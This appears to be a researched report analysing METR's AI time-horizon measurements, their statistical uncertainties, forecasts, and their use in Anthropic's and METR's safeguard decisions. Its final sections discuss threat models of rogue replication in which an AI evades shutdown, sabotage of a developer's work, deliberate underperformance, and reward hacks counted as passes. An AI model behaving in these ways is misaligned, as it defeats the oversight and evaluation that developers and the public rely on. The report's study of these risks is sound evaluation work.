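- A common slope. All systems share one value of β, and only the horizon differs between them.
- A reliability ceiling. METR multiplies each predicted success rate by 0.995, so that the curve always allows for at least a 0.5% chance of failure. This limits the cost of a single failure to 5.3 points. METR took the idea from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts.
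- A ceiling with linked attempts. METR also allows for the fact that repeated attempts at one task resemble each other, so that several failures on the same easy task count for less.
- Least squares. METR minimises the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates instead of maximising the likelihood. A failure then costs almost the same whether the curve predicted 99% or 99.9%.

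Other approaches replace the logistic curve with one of a different shape. The Cauchy curve approaches 100% success much more slowly. If both curves have the same 50% and 80% horizons, the Cauchy curve predicts about 95% success where the logistic curve predicts 99.9%. METR fitted the Cauchy curve both by likelihood and by least squares. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats a failed task as a death. It allows the risk of failure to rise or fall as a task goes on. Ord's half-life model is the special case in which that risk stays constant.

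The remaining four methods assume no particular formula. A rolling average takes the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Local regression (LOESS) fits a short line around each length, using half the data and giving the nearest tasks the most weight. A monotone spline and isotonic regression both require success to fall or stay level as tasks get longer, and the spline joins many smooth pieces into one curve.

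For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR's separate test of errors in the human times allows a closer look at four of the fits for Opus 4.6. METR gave the corrected horizons and the percentage by which each had changed, from which the approximate horizons before correction follow:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
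|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's standard) | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Logistic with a reliability ceiling | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Weibull | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Logistic, common slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |

The largest of these differences comes from changing the slope while keeping the logistic shape. All the 50% horizons are well inside the published 95% interval, which is one reason METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

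### Which curve predicts best

A flexible curve can follow the existing results closely and still predict new ones badly. METR therefore used cross-validation, which tests a curve on results not used to fit it. It removed one family of tasks from one system's data, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the system's results on that family. It repeated this for every family and every system. METR left out whole families because results on similar tasks would otherwise make the missing results too easy to predict.

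The common-slope curve made the best predictions, whether METR scored them by likelihood or by squared error. METR also tried moving each system's slope part of the way towards the average, and the predictions improved the further it moved them. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits performed similarly. Nguyen and Fithian later compared common and separate slopes again with 26 systems, and the common slope did better on 11 of 12 measures.

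This is a good reason to prefer 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, at least if one accepts the human times. The common slope also makes the result less sensitive to errors in those times. When METR corrected for these errors, the common-slope figure fell by 6%, while the figures from the other three curves in the table fell by 36 to 39%.

If all systems share the same slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for each of them, about a fifth on these figures. In METR's published horizons, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rises from four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to ten for Opus 4.6. The cross-validation result suggests that at least part of this rise is noise in the estimated slopes. The true slopes could still differ by amounts too small to measure with 228 tasks.

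A single logistic curve, whatever its slope, still ties success on short tasks to success on long ones. In a January 2026 post for METR, Kwa therefore called a monotone spline better but gave three reasons why METR had not used one. The suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. METR also wanted a method that was easy to understand and fast to run, because reproducing all the results and their intervals takes about 300,000 fits. Kwa recommended splines to anyone with a large enough set of tasks who wants to measure horizons at high success rates.

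### Why TH1.1 figures above 16 hours are unreliable

Cross-validation can't show which curve is right for tasks longer than those in the suite. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so two curves can fit every available result about equally well and still differ beyond that point. The upper end of the curve is poorly constrained even before the horizon reaches 30 hours, because locating the point where success falls to 50% requires tasks both shorter and longer than that point.

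Consider two invented systems with a slope of 0.6, one with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and one with a horizon of 32:

| Human time of the task | Success with a 16-hour horizon | Success with a 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 60% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 60% |
| 30 hours | 41% | 51% |

The second system's horizon is twice as long, but its success rate is only about ten percentage points higher at each task length. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and a system usually either always passes or always fails each one. In that case, chance in the selection of tasks typically moves its success rate on them by about nine points, which is about as much as doubling the horizon does. Shorter tasks provide more evidence, but estimating a horizon of 16 or 32 hours from success on four-hour tasks requires the right slope, which is itself uncertain.

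When METR added noise to the human times and refitted the curves, the local regression for Opus 4.6 never fell to 50% in some refits and therefore gave no 50% horizon. A logistic curve with a downward slope always reaches 50% somewhere, so METR's standard method produces a number even when the system's success rate hasn't fallen that far on any task in the suite.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that longer tasks are needed to measure stronger systems. The longest task is less than twice as long as the 16-hour limit in the warning METR issued in May. The warning does not apply to the 27-hour figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, which comes from TH2.

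### Nguyen and Fithian's conversion from time to difficulty

All of METR's logistic fits assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Going from two minutes to four should reduce the odds of success by the same factor as going from two hours to four. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with two new models. Their first model is:

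log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

- p is the system's chance of passing a task with human time t.
- α is the system's ability, a single number for each system.
- β is the slope, which all systems share.
- f converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. It is the same for every system and never decreases.

If f is a straight line, this is METR's common-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian instead made f a monotone spline that can bend at four places between its ends. METR had already tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each system, and they did no better than the common slope. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate fitting is probably the reason. When all 26 systems share one spline, every system's results help determine its shape.

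The second model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It gives each task a latent difficulty, a number that nobody observes directly and that the model infers from which systems pass the task. If a ten-minute task defeats all but the best systems, the model gives it a higher difficulty than other ten-minute tasks. Each task's difficulty has three parts:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

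The family effect raises or lowers all the tasks in a family together, which makes METR's square-root weighting unnecessary. The task effect covers what is specific to one task. The model also accounts for the similarity between repeated attempts at the same task.

To fit the model, the computer uses the current version of f to estimate the difficulties and abilities, uses those estimates to improve f, and repeats. To get a time horizon, it then averages the chance of success over easy and hard tasks of each length and finds the length at which the average is 50%.

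### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted conversion is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones. Moss had also applied item response theory to METR's data and judged that the relationship had little curvature, using a model that assumed a straight line and checking the remaining differences by eye. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape from the data and tested it on new tasks.

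For that test, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group with a model fitted to the other four. They used four kinds of score, two of which evaluate the time horizons directly. In the score for 50% horizons, a horizon loses half a point each time the system fails a task shorter than the horizon or passes a longer one. In the score for 80% horizons, it loses 0.8 points for each failure on a shorter task and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. They combined the four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 measures. Both of their models did better than the common-slope curve on all 12.

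Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the period of GPT-4. A straight line fits these systems badly because it has to cut through the flat stretch, and some of their new 50% horizons are outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the evidence is convincing only when the systems are combined. All three curves almost coincide for the strongest systems, so the spline barely changes the horizons of recent systems on TH1.1.

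Nobody has established why the stretch is flat. One possibility is that human times in this range are a poor measure of difficulty, because baseliners spent so much of them reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer. A 15-minute task could therefore have longer instructions than a 5-minute task without being much harder for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian did not test this explanation, because they assumed that the human times are sound.

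### Equal ratios and equal gains

The flat stretch affects how increases in the horizon compare. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising it from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

An invented example shows how different two such jumps can be. Suppose each doubling of human time halves the odds of success, except that the whole stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only as much difficulty as half a doubling would elsewhere. Three systems would then have these success rates:

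| 50% horizon | Success on 10-minute tasks | Success on 1-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 46% | 27% |
| 30 minutes | 54% | 33% |
| 5 hours | 92% | 83% |

The first tenfold increase in horizon raises success on one-hour tasks by 6 percentage points, and the second raises it by 50. The first increase multiplies the system's odds of success on every task by about 1.3, and the second multiplies them by 10. The first system needs only a small gain in ability to reach a 30-minute horizon, because almost all the tasks between its current horizon and 30 minutes are about as hard as those it already passes half the time.

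Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores (α) from their second model. These scores have no natural unit, so the researchers stretched and shifted the scale to fit METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The adjusted scores were almost identical to METR's figures, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly closer to them than the same model's time horizons were.

A high R² is unsurprising when systems range from very weak to very strong, and stretching and shifting the scale gave the ability scores an advantage. But that adjustment can't remove a bend in the middle of the scale, and the model's own horizons differ from METR's mainly between 2 and 30 minutes. The match probably arises because METR's method estimates ability from results on all tasks, then converts it into time with a straight line. The true conversion is close to straight over the whole suite, so the ability estimate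 is still good even where the conversion into time is inaccurate.

The values on METR's chart may therefore be ability scores, which differ slightly from time horizons. If so, equal distances on the chart represent equal gains in ability, meaning that each gain multiplies the odds of passing any given task by the same factor. But a figure of ten minutes then isn't necessarily the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's model are better estimates of that length, but equal ratios between them no longer represent equal gains in ability. No single set of numbers can have both properties as long as the conversion is bent.

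One could publish an ability score instead of a time horizon. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Nguyen and Fithian point out that such an index is harder to interpret because it has no familiar unit. They suggest publishing time horizons together with a chart of success rates at fixed task lengths, such as 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. On their chart, the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, so readers can see that a move from one horizon to the other is small.

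Nobody knows the shape of the conversion for tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue, and another flat or unusually steep stretch could follow. Cotra suggests that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones. If so, a month-long project would be little harder for an AI system than one of its parts, which would produce a flat stretch, and a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from 80 hours to several hundred. If long projects instead required skills that shorter tasks never test, the conversion would become steeper, and the horizon could almost stop growing while the systems continued to improve.

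## Why the growth rate is steadier than the level

A change in how time horizons are measured can double or halve an AI system's horizon but barely affect the doubling time. In the November 2026 reanalysis of METR's human times, ErnestScribbler could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The arithmetic of doubling times explains why, and also shows what kind of error would change them.

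### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose the best system has a horizon of h₁ on one date and h₂ on a later date. The doubling time D is the time between the dates divided by the number of doublings:

D = time between the dates / (log₂ h₂ − log₂ h₁)

If METR's baseliners were slower than typical professionals by the same factor on every task, correcting the human times would subtract the same amount from the logarithm of each horizon, leaving the difference between them unchanged. With a factor of two, a rise from 2 hours to 16 would become a rise from 1 hour to 8, which is still three doublings. METR fits a line through many systems instead of comparing two, but the correction would move every point on its logarithmic chart down by the same distance, so the line would keep its slope.

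Errors that grow with task length don't cancel. Let t be a task's recorded human time and T its true one, and suppose that T = k × t^a, where k and a are constants. If a = 1, every time is wrong by the same factor. If a is greater than 1, the ratio of true to recorded time rises as tasks get longer. Substituting this into METR's formula gives a curve of the same shape, with slope β/a and a corrected horizon H:

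log₂ H = log₂ k + a × log₂ h

The term log₂ k cancels when we compare two systems, but a multiplies the number of doublings between them and so divides the doubling time. In the earlier example, where faster baseliners did the harder tasks, recorded times of 1 and 8 hours corresponded to true times of 1 and 16 hours. The true times therefore span four doublings where the recorded times span three, so a = 4/3 and a measured doubling time of four months should be three.

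Even a modest change in the doubling time requires a large error on long tasks. If a = 1.1 and one-minute tasks have the right human time, a task recorded as 30 hours takes about 63 hours, but the doubling time falls only from 3.6 months to 3.3. There are nearly 11 doublings between one minute and 30 hours, so a twofold error at 30 hours adds only about one more. Thomas Kwa argues in the January 2026 post for METR that even errors related to length wouldn't affect the long-run doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

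The known sources of error divide as follows:

| Source of error | How it varies with task length | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseliners generally too fast or too slow | Same factor at every length | Unaffected |
| Geometric instead of arithmetic mean | Same factor if people's times vary equally at every length | Unaffected |
| Pass mark too lenient | Same factor if reviewers would reject the same share of passes at every length and systems share a slope | Unaffected |
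| Time spent reading instructions | Makes short tasks look longest relative to the real work | Too long |
| Omission of failed human attempts | Probably shortens long tasks most, because people fail them more often | Too long |
| Stronger baseliners on harder tasks (untested) | Shortens hard tasks | Too long |
| Overestimates among the longest recorded times | Lengthens the longest tasks | Too short for recent years |
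| Experts' estimates for long tasks | Unknown direction | Too long or too short |

Some of the errors in the lower half of the table have opposite effects, and some are small. Even if counting failed attempts raised the weakest system's horizon by 28% and the strongest system's by 47%, the two ends of ErnestScribbler's range, this would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth over the whole record.

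The software mistake described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also affected recent systems more than earlier ones. Correcting it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12. Measured from the 3.5-minute horizon of GPT-4's March 2023 version, the implied doubling time rises from 133 days to 138.

Systems also tend to fail the same tasks. If METR's tasks are unusually hard, most systems' horizons come out lower together, and part of the error cancels when METR compares them. Kwa says this makes the uncertainty in comparisons between systems "a bit smaller" than the uncertainty in each horizon. Some error remains because some systems have particular strengths, as Opus 4.6 did on optimisation problems.

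If all systems share one slope, changing the success rate from 50% to 80% shouldn't affect the doubling time. METR doesn't assume a shared slope in its published horizons. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, which came out just under a year later, the 50% horizon doubled every 97 days and the 80% horizon every 156 days. Noise in the slopes probably explains some of the difference.

### Doubling times on TH1 and TH1.1

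The change of task suite in January 2026 moved some systems' horizons by more than half. METR calculated the doubling time on both suites for three periods, with 95% intervals where available:

| AI systems included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The exact agreement since 2019 is weaker evidence than it looks. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so both calculations use their TH1 horizons, and only the later points could differ. METR notes that the combined trend is also slightly less straight than the original one.

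For systems since 2023, the doubling time fell by 21%, from 165 days to 131. This is a substantial change, because horizons grow 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval, but 165 days is outside the new interval. The two calculations also used slightly different sets of systems, because METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 it had tested on TH1.

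GPT-4's March 2023 version and Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 32 months apart. Between them, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes to 289 on TH1, or 5.7 doublings, and from 3.5 minutes to 320 on TH1.1, or 6.5 doublings. Most of the extra growth on TH1.1 comes from GPT-4's lower starting point, and the rest from Opus 4.5's higher figure. GPT-4's horizon is also in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where METR's curve fits poorly.

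The same error matters less over a longer period. Kwa writes that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's true horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time would be about 163 days with the first value and about 196 with the second. A sixfold error in the starting value therefore changes the doubling time by only about a sixth.

Over a single year, a much smaller error has a larger effect. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were six hours instead of 12, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would rise from 97 days to 134. Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could therefore distort METR's estimate of the acceleration in 2025 while barely affecting the trend since 2019.

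Both suites still show some acceleration. On TH1 alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days for systems since 2019 to 109 days for systems since 2024. The change of tasks can't have caused that drop, although METR's estimates for long tasks might have contributed to it. The growth rate is steadier than the level when the measurement method changes, but it hasn't been constant over time.

### Several trends fit the same record

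A doubling time summarises a trend only if growth is exponential. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested this assumption by fitting four trends in ability to the TH1.1 results. If ability follows a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. A quadratic trend accelerates, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. A power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating trend eventually levels off.

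Moss compared the four with a score for how well each trend predicts results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, which Moss considers too little to choose between them. The forecasts, however, differ by years. These are the average dates on which the 50% horizon reaches two lengths, with 95% intervals:

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
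| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss included 125 years because the AI Futures Project used it in a forecast of when AI could take over programming. Moss also tried a trend in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The data provided almost no information about that date, and the estimate stayed close to Moss's starting assumption.

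Kwa objected that METR has results going back to 2019, and guessed that an exponential trend or a slightly accelerating power law would fit them best. Moss then added the older systems. The scores became even closer, differing by about three points, but all four smooth trends fit poorly around a bend in the record before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Moss prefers to leave the older systems out. This is reasonable for a forecast, but it removes the period that would best distinguish a steady trend from an accelerating one.

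The data provide evidence against a power-law slowdown. When Moss fitted a power law that could either speed up or slow down, the fit favoured speeding up. The data don't rule out a saturating trend, because its ceiling can lie just beyond the existing results.

Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). This agrees with METR's 131 days, but both estimates use the same attempts and treat the human times as exact, so the agreement supports the calculation more than the data. Kwa sees a good argument that growth will eventually accelerate, because an AI system able to do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon. But there is little evidence about how sharply growth would accelerate, and changing that assumption alone in the AI Futures Project's model moves its date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

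### METR's update of November 2026

The 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time come from METR's update of 20 November 2026, which covers abilities that matter in AI research and development. The tasks in TH2 have checkable answers, and METR estimates that many would take people far longer than the tasks in the original suite.

Kinniment and colleagues also compared AI systems with people directly. On coding and optimisation tasks, the systems usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. This comparison doesn't involve converting successes into hours, so it avoids many of the errors in human completion times, though the result still depends on which people METR chose.

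The new doubling time is a little shorter than the 131 days (4.3 months) on TH1.1 and falls just below Moss's interval. Growth could be accelerating, but the difference could also come from the change in tasks, since the previous change of suite also shortened the doubling time for recent systems. Moss also warns that the interval is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty in the human times. The two figures therefore support a current doubling time of about four months more strongly than they support a speed-up during 2026.

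Comparing figures from different suites gives a misleading growth rate, because an error in one suite affects only one end of the comparison and doesn't cancel. The implied doubling time is 5.1 months from Opus 4.5's figure on TH1.1 to the 27 hours on TH2, but 7.7 months if the starting point is Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

A forecast by Cotra shows how easily this can confuse a reader. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The February estimate for Opus 4.6 made this look much too low, but the 27 hours METR measured in November is close to it. The forecast was for METR's older tasks, though, so the match doesn't prove it right.

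The update also included more open-ended tasks. AI systems are improving at work that is hard to score, but they are still weaker at it than at coding. Newsroom America attributes the gap partly to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding successful attempts. This works well when a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that AI systems did poorly on open-ended ones.

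The 3.6-month figure can't be applied to this kind of work because the AI systems' success rate on the test-design task was zero, which leaves no level from which to measure growth. Later systems might improve quickly or slowly.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside the two companies to argue that growth on real work is much slower. The ratios in the essay imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 26.7 hours for the best systems on METR's scale in September 2026. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If so, the gap between benchmark horizons and real-work horizons would keep widening, and a fixed factor couldn't convert one into the other.

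The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's measurements. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, as the common-slope curve for Opus 4.6 suggests, it would be a little over five hours, which is still about 26 times OpenAI's internal figure. The evidence on growth is weaker, because June to October covers little more than one doubling at METR's current rate, and a change in the mix of work could hide that much growth. Naam's argument is a good reason not to assume that real work follows METR's trend, but a few months of data can't establish that it follows a different one.

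### Converting errors in hours into months

When growth is exponential, an error in a system's horizon is equivalent to an error in the date on which the trend reaches a given length:

error in months = log₂(factor) × doubling time

The same factor matters less when growth is faster:

| Error in the horizon | 3.6 months per doubling | 4.3 months per doubling | 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
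| Factor of 2 | 3.6 months | 4.3 months | 7 months |
| Factor of 5 | 8.4 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| Factor of 10 | 12 months | 14 months | 23 months |

For the system that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's two definitions of an 80% horizon gave 110 minutes and 5 minutes, a factor of 22. At 4.3 months per doubling, horizons under the second definition should lag by about 19 months. Moss's exponential forecast has a similar gap, with the 80% horizon reaching one month in February 2029 under the first definition and in October 2030 under the second, 20 months later. Moss describes the difference as no more than about a year, but that is only roughly true, and only for the accelerating trends.

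The next table lists the variations for Opus 4.6. A negative number of months means the system was further back on the trend than the published 12-hour figure suggests. The last three rows apply general findings about human times to that figure.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Draw other tasks of the same kind (95% interval) | 5.3 to 66 hours | −4.2 to +8.9 months |
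| Restore the software mistake | 14.5 hours | +1.0 |
| Leave out public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | −2.7 |
| Remove estimated noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | −2.3 |
| Leave out public tasks and remove noise (four curves) | 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes | −4.4 to −4.0 |
| Give all systems a common slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | −1.9 |
| Use a common slope and remove noise | about 7 hours 50 minutes | −2.2 |
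| Add a reliability ceiling, or use a Weibull curve | 11 hours 10 minutes | −0.4 |
| Count failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes | 9 hours | −1.5 |
| Use the arithmetic mean of human times | about 15 hours | +1.2 |
| Count failed human attempts | 15 to 18 hours | +1.3 to +2.0 |
| Make all baseliners faster or slower by the typical difference between people | 5 to 28 hours | −4.3 to +4.3 |

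These shifts can't be added together. The common slope and the noise correction overlap most, because both correct for a curve that is too flat. Multiplying their separate effects would give about 5 hours 20 minutes, but METR got 7 hours 50 minutes when it applied both. Counting failures on easy tasks as passes corrects for the same flatness, so it would probably add little to the effect of a common slope.

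The effect of leaving out public tasks overlaps much less with the effect of removing noise. Multiplying the two gives about 4 hours 35 minutes, not far below the results METR obtained with both changes. But the 95% interval already allows for a different choice of tasks, so applying the effect of leaving out public tasks to its lower end would partly count the same uncertainty twice. The 12-hour figure already includes the software correction.

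A general error in the baseliners' speed multiplies every human time by the same factor, so it can be combined with any other row. Adjusting for failed attempts and adjusting for noise move the horizon in opposite directions. Applying both adjustments to the published figure gives roughly 10 to 11 hours, but nobody has recalculated the horizon with the two together, and the failures might also change METR's estimate of the noise.

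Every row except the sampling interval shifts the date by less than five months at the current rate. Changing the kind of work produces larger gaps in level. In 2025, METR found a 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use, which would correspond to 19 to 24 months if both time horizons doubled every 3.6 months.

An error in the doubling time behaves differently, because its effect grows with the distance of the forecast. Starting from 27 hours, these are the times needed to reach a working month of 167 hours and a working year of about 2,000:

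| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| 4.3 months | 11 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |

If the true starting point were 13.5 hours instead of 27, AI would reach time horizons of one month and one year of work one doubling time later than forecast. Using a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 moves the forecast for the one-month horizon back by nine months and the forecast for the one-year horizon back by 21.

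## How task length has been used in safeguard decisions

Developers and evaluators have mostly used task length to argue that a danger was not yet close. Anthropic did so under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, as did METR when it assessed two OpenAI models in 2025. In 2026, both organisations relied more on broad judgements about how fast AI was improving.

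### Anthropic's 2-to-8-hour checkpoint

In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic (2024) set capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A model would cross the threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic would then need at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

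Anthropic also set a lower checkpoint, which a model would reach once it could do many kinds of two- to eight-hour software tasks on its own. If a model couldn't do this, Anthropic would conclude that it hadn't reached the research threshold either. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, the security standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It also promised to publish a progress update, specify the safeguards for the research threshold in more detail, and begin testing for that threshold directly.

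The checkpoint was weaker than the rule it replaced. Under the first version of the policy, from September 2023, similar abilities automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It later concluded that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, didn't require the ASL-3 standard.

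Anthropic gave no success rate for the checkpoint, although the rate can determine whether a model has reached it. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which is above the checkpoint's 2-to-8-hour range, and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is below it. Anthropic defined the hours as the time "a domain expert human" would need, but didn't specify whether this expert already knows the code. In a small METR comparison, contractors took 6 to 19 times as long as maintainers, who already knew the code.

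The tests used at the checkpoint also changed. Anthropic's early policy named placeholder tasks, and by 2024 the company had replaced them with tests it considered better evidence about "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the old rules could be read as requiring an amendment before such a change. From October 2024, the policy instead required Anthropic to argue from the best available evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said it did this because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

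On METR's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was below the range, and that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released just under a year later, was above it. A model that has passed the checkpoint may still be far from replacing a researcher, but Anthropic can no longer use the checkpoint to show this and has to assess the model directly against the research threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even though it did not consider the threshold crossed.

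Tests of research ability were also running out of difficult tasks. *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation in one system card, the document it publishes with a new model. Heavy users' median estimate was that the model sped up their work by a factor of two. One objection in the thread is that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work, as an earlier METR study had found.

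### METR's risk arguments for two OpenAI models

METR made its first such argument about GPT-5, in August 2025. It concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create either of two dangers, which it considers precursors to AI systems taking control from people:

- Automated AI research, in which AI makes AI researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion.
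- Rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of people, keeps them, and evades shutdown.

GPT-5's measured 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was part of the evidence. METR also assessed whether the model might sabotage its developer's work.

In November 2025, METR applied the same approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but left out sabotage, because it had struggled to decide which kinds to include. Both remaining dangers could arise inside a company before it releases a model, so METR tried to estimate the capabilities of both the current model and the most capable one OpenAI might develop over the next six months.

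METR first checked whether the new model's 50% horizon fitted the existing trend, and it did. METR then resampled its data many times, each time calculating a horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models, and projected the trend forward. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally before the release. Finally, METR took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded and compared it with what the two dangers would require.

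This worst-case projection was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most other ways of extending the trend would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger. The table compares several figures from the assessment with those 20 hours:

| 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Length | How many times longer 20 hours is |
|---|---|---|
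| Measured | 2 hours 42 minutes | 7.4 |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes | 5.8 |
| With reward hacks counted as passes | 3 hours 50 minutes | 5.2 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 5 hours 50 minutes | 3.4 |
| Worst-case projection for OpenAI's models in April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes | 1.5 |

The current model was therefore well below 20 hours, but the projection was much closer. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 1.5 is only a little over two months of progress. The full margin was larger because METR used 20 hours as a length that would still be too short to be dangerous.

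METR's task suite could support the claim that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was far below 20 hours, but it would have been much less useful for detecting a model that had reached 20 hours. To see how long a horizon the suite could measure, METR combined the best result any system had achieved on each task. A hypothetical system with these results would have a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

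### Why METR thought 20 hours was too short

METR still had to explain why a model with a 20-hour horizon couldn't cause the two dangers. It listed software projects that would take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game by interacting with it, and predicted that models on the existing trend would fail at them more than half the time. It also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so the models would often fail even at tasks that take an expert a day.

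For AI research, METR pointed out that people have to review, correct and understand the code an AI system writes, which in at least some areas takes more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves. Even if the AI system wrote code instantly, the speed-up in those areas would be less than tenfold. A greater speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision, and METR didn't think models with such high failure rates could do this.

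Rogue replication would also require high reliability. An AI system would have to earn or steal resources while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR thought this work was much more complex than its test tasks.

METR also argued that its tests tended to overstate practical ability. AI systems that could solve many hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025, METR had studied experienced open-source developers and found that AI gave them little or no productivity gain, even on short tasks, although the best models already had 50% horizons of about an hour. METR therefore treated its horizons as a rough upper bound on what the models could do in practice.

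This part of the case assumes that AI systems will continue to do worse in practice than in tests. That assumption was reasonable in 2025, when METR had direct evidence of the gap, but a longer time horizon can't show whether the gap has closed. *November 2025 progress report*, METR's research plan, lists the relationship between benchmark scores and real-world ability as a subject for further work.

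METR required other evidence too:

- It read the model's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and found none.
- It tried two other scaffolds, which appeared to perform worse than its own.
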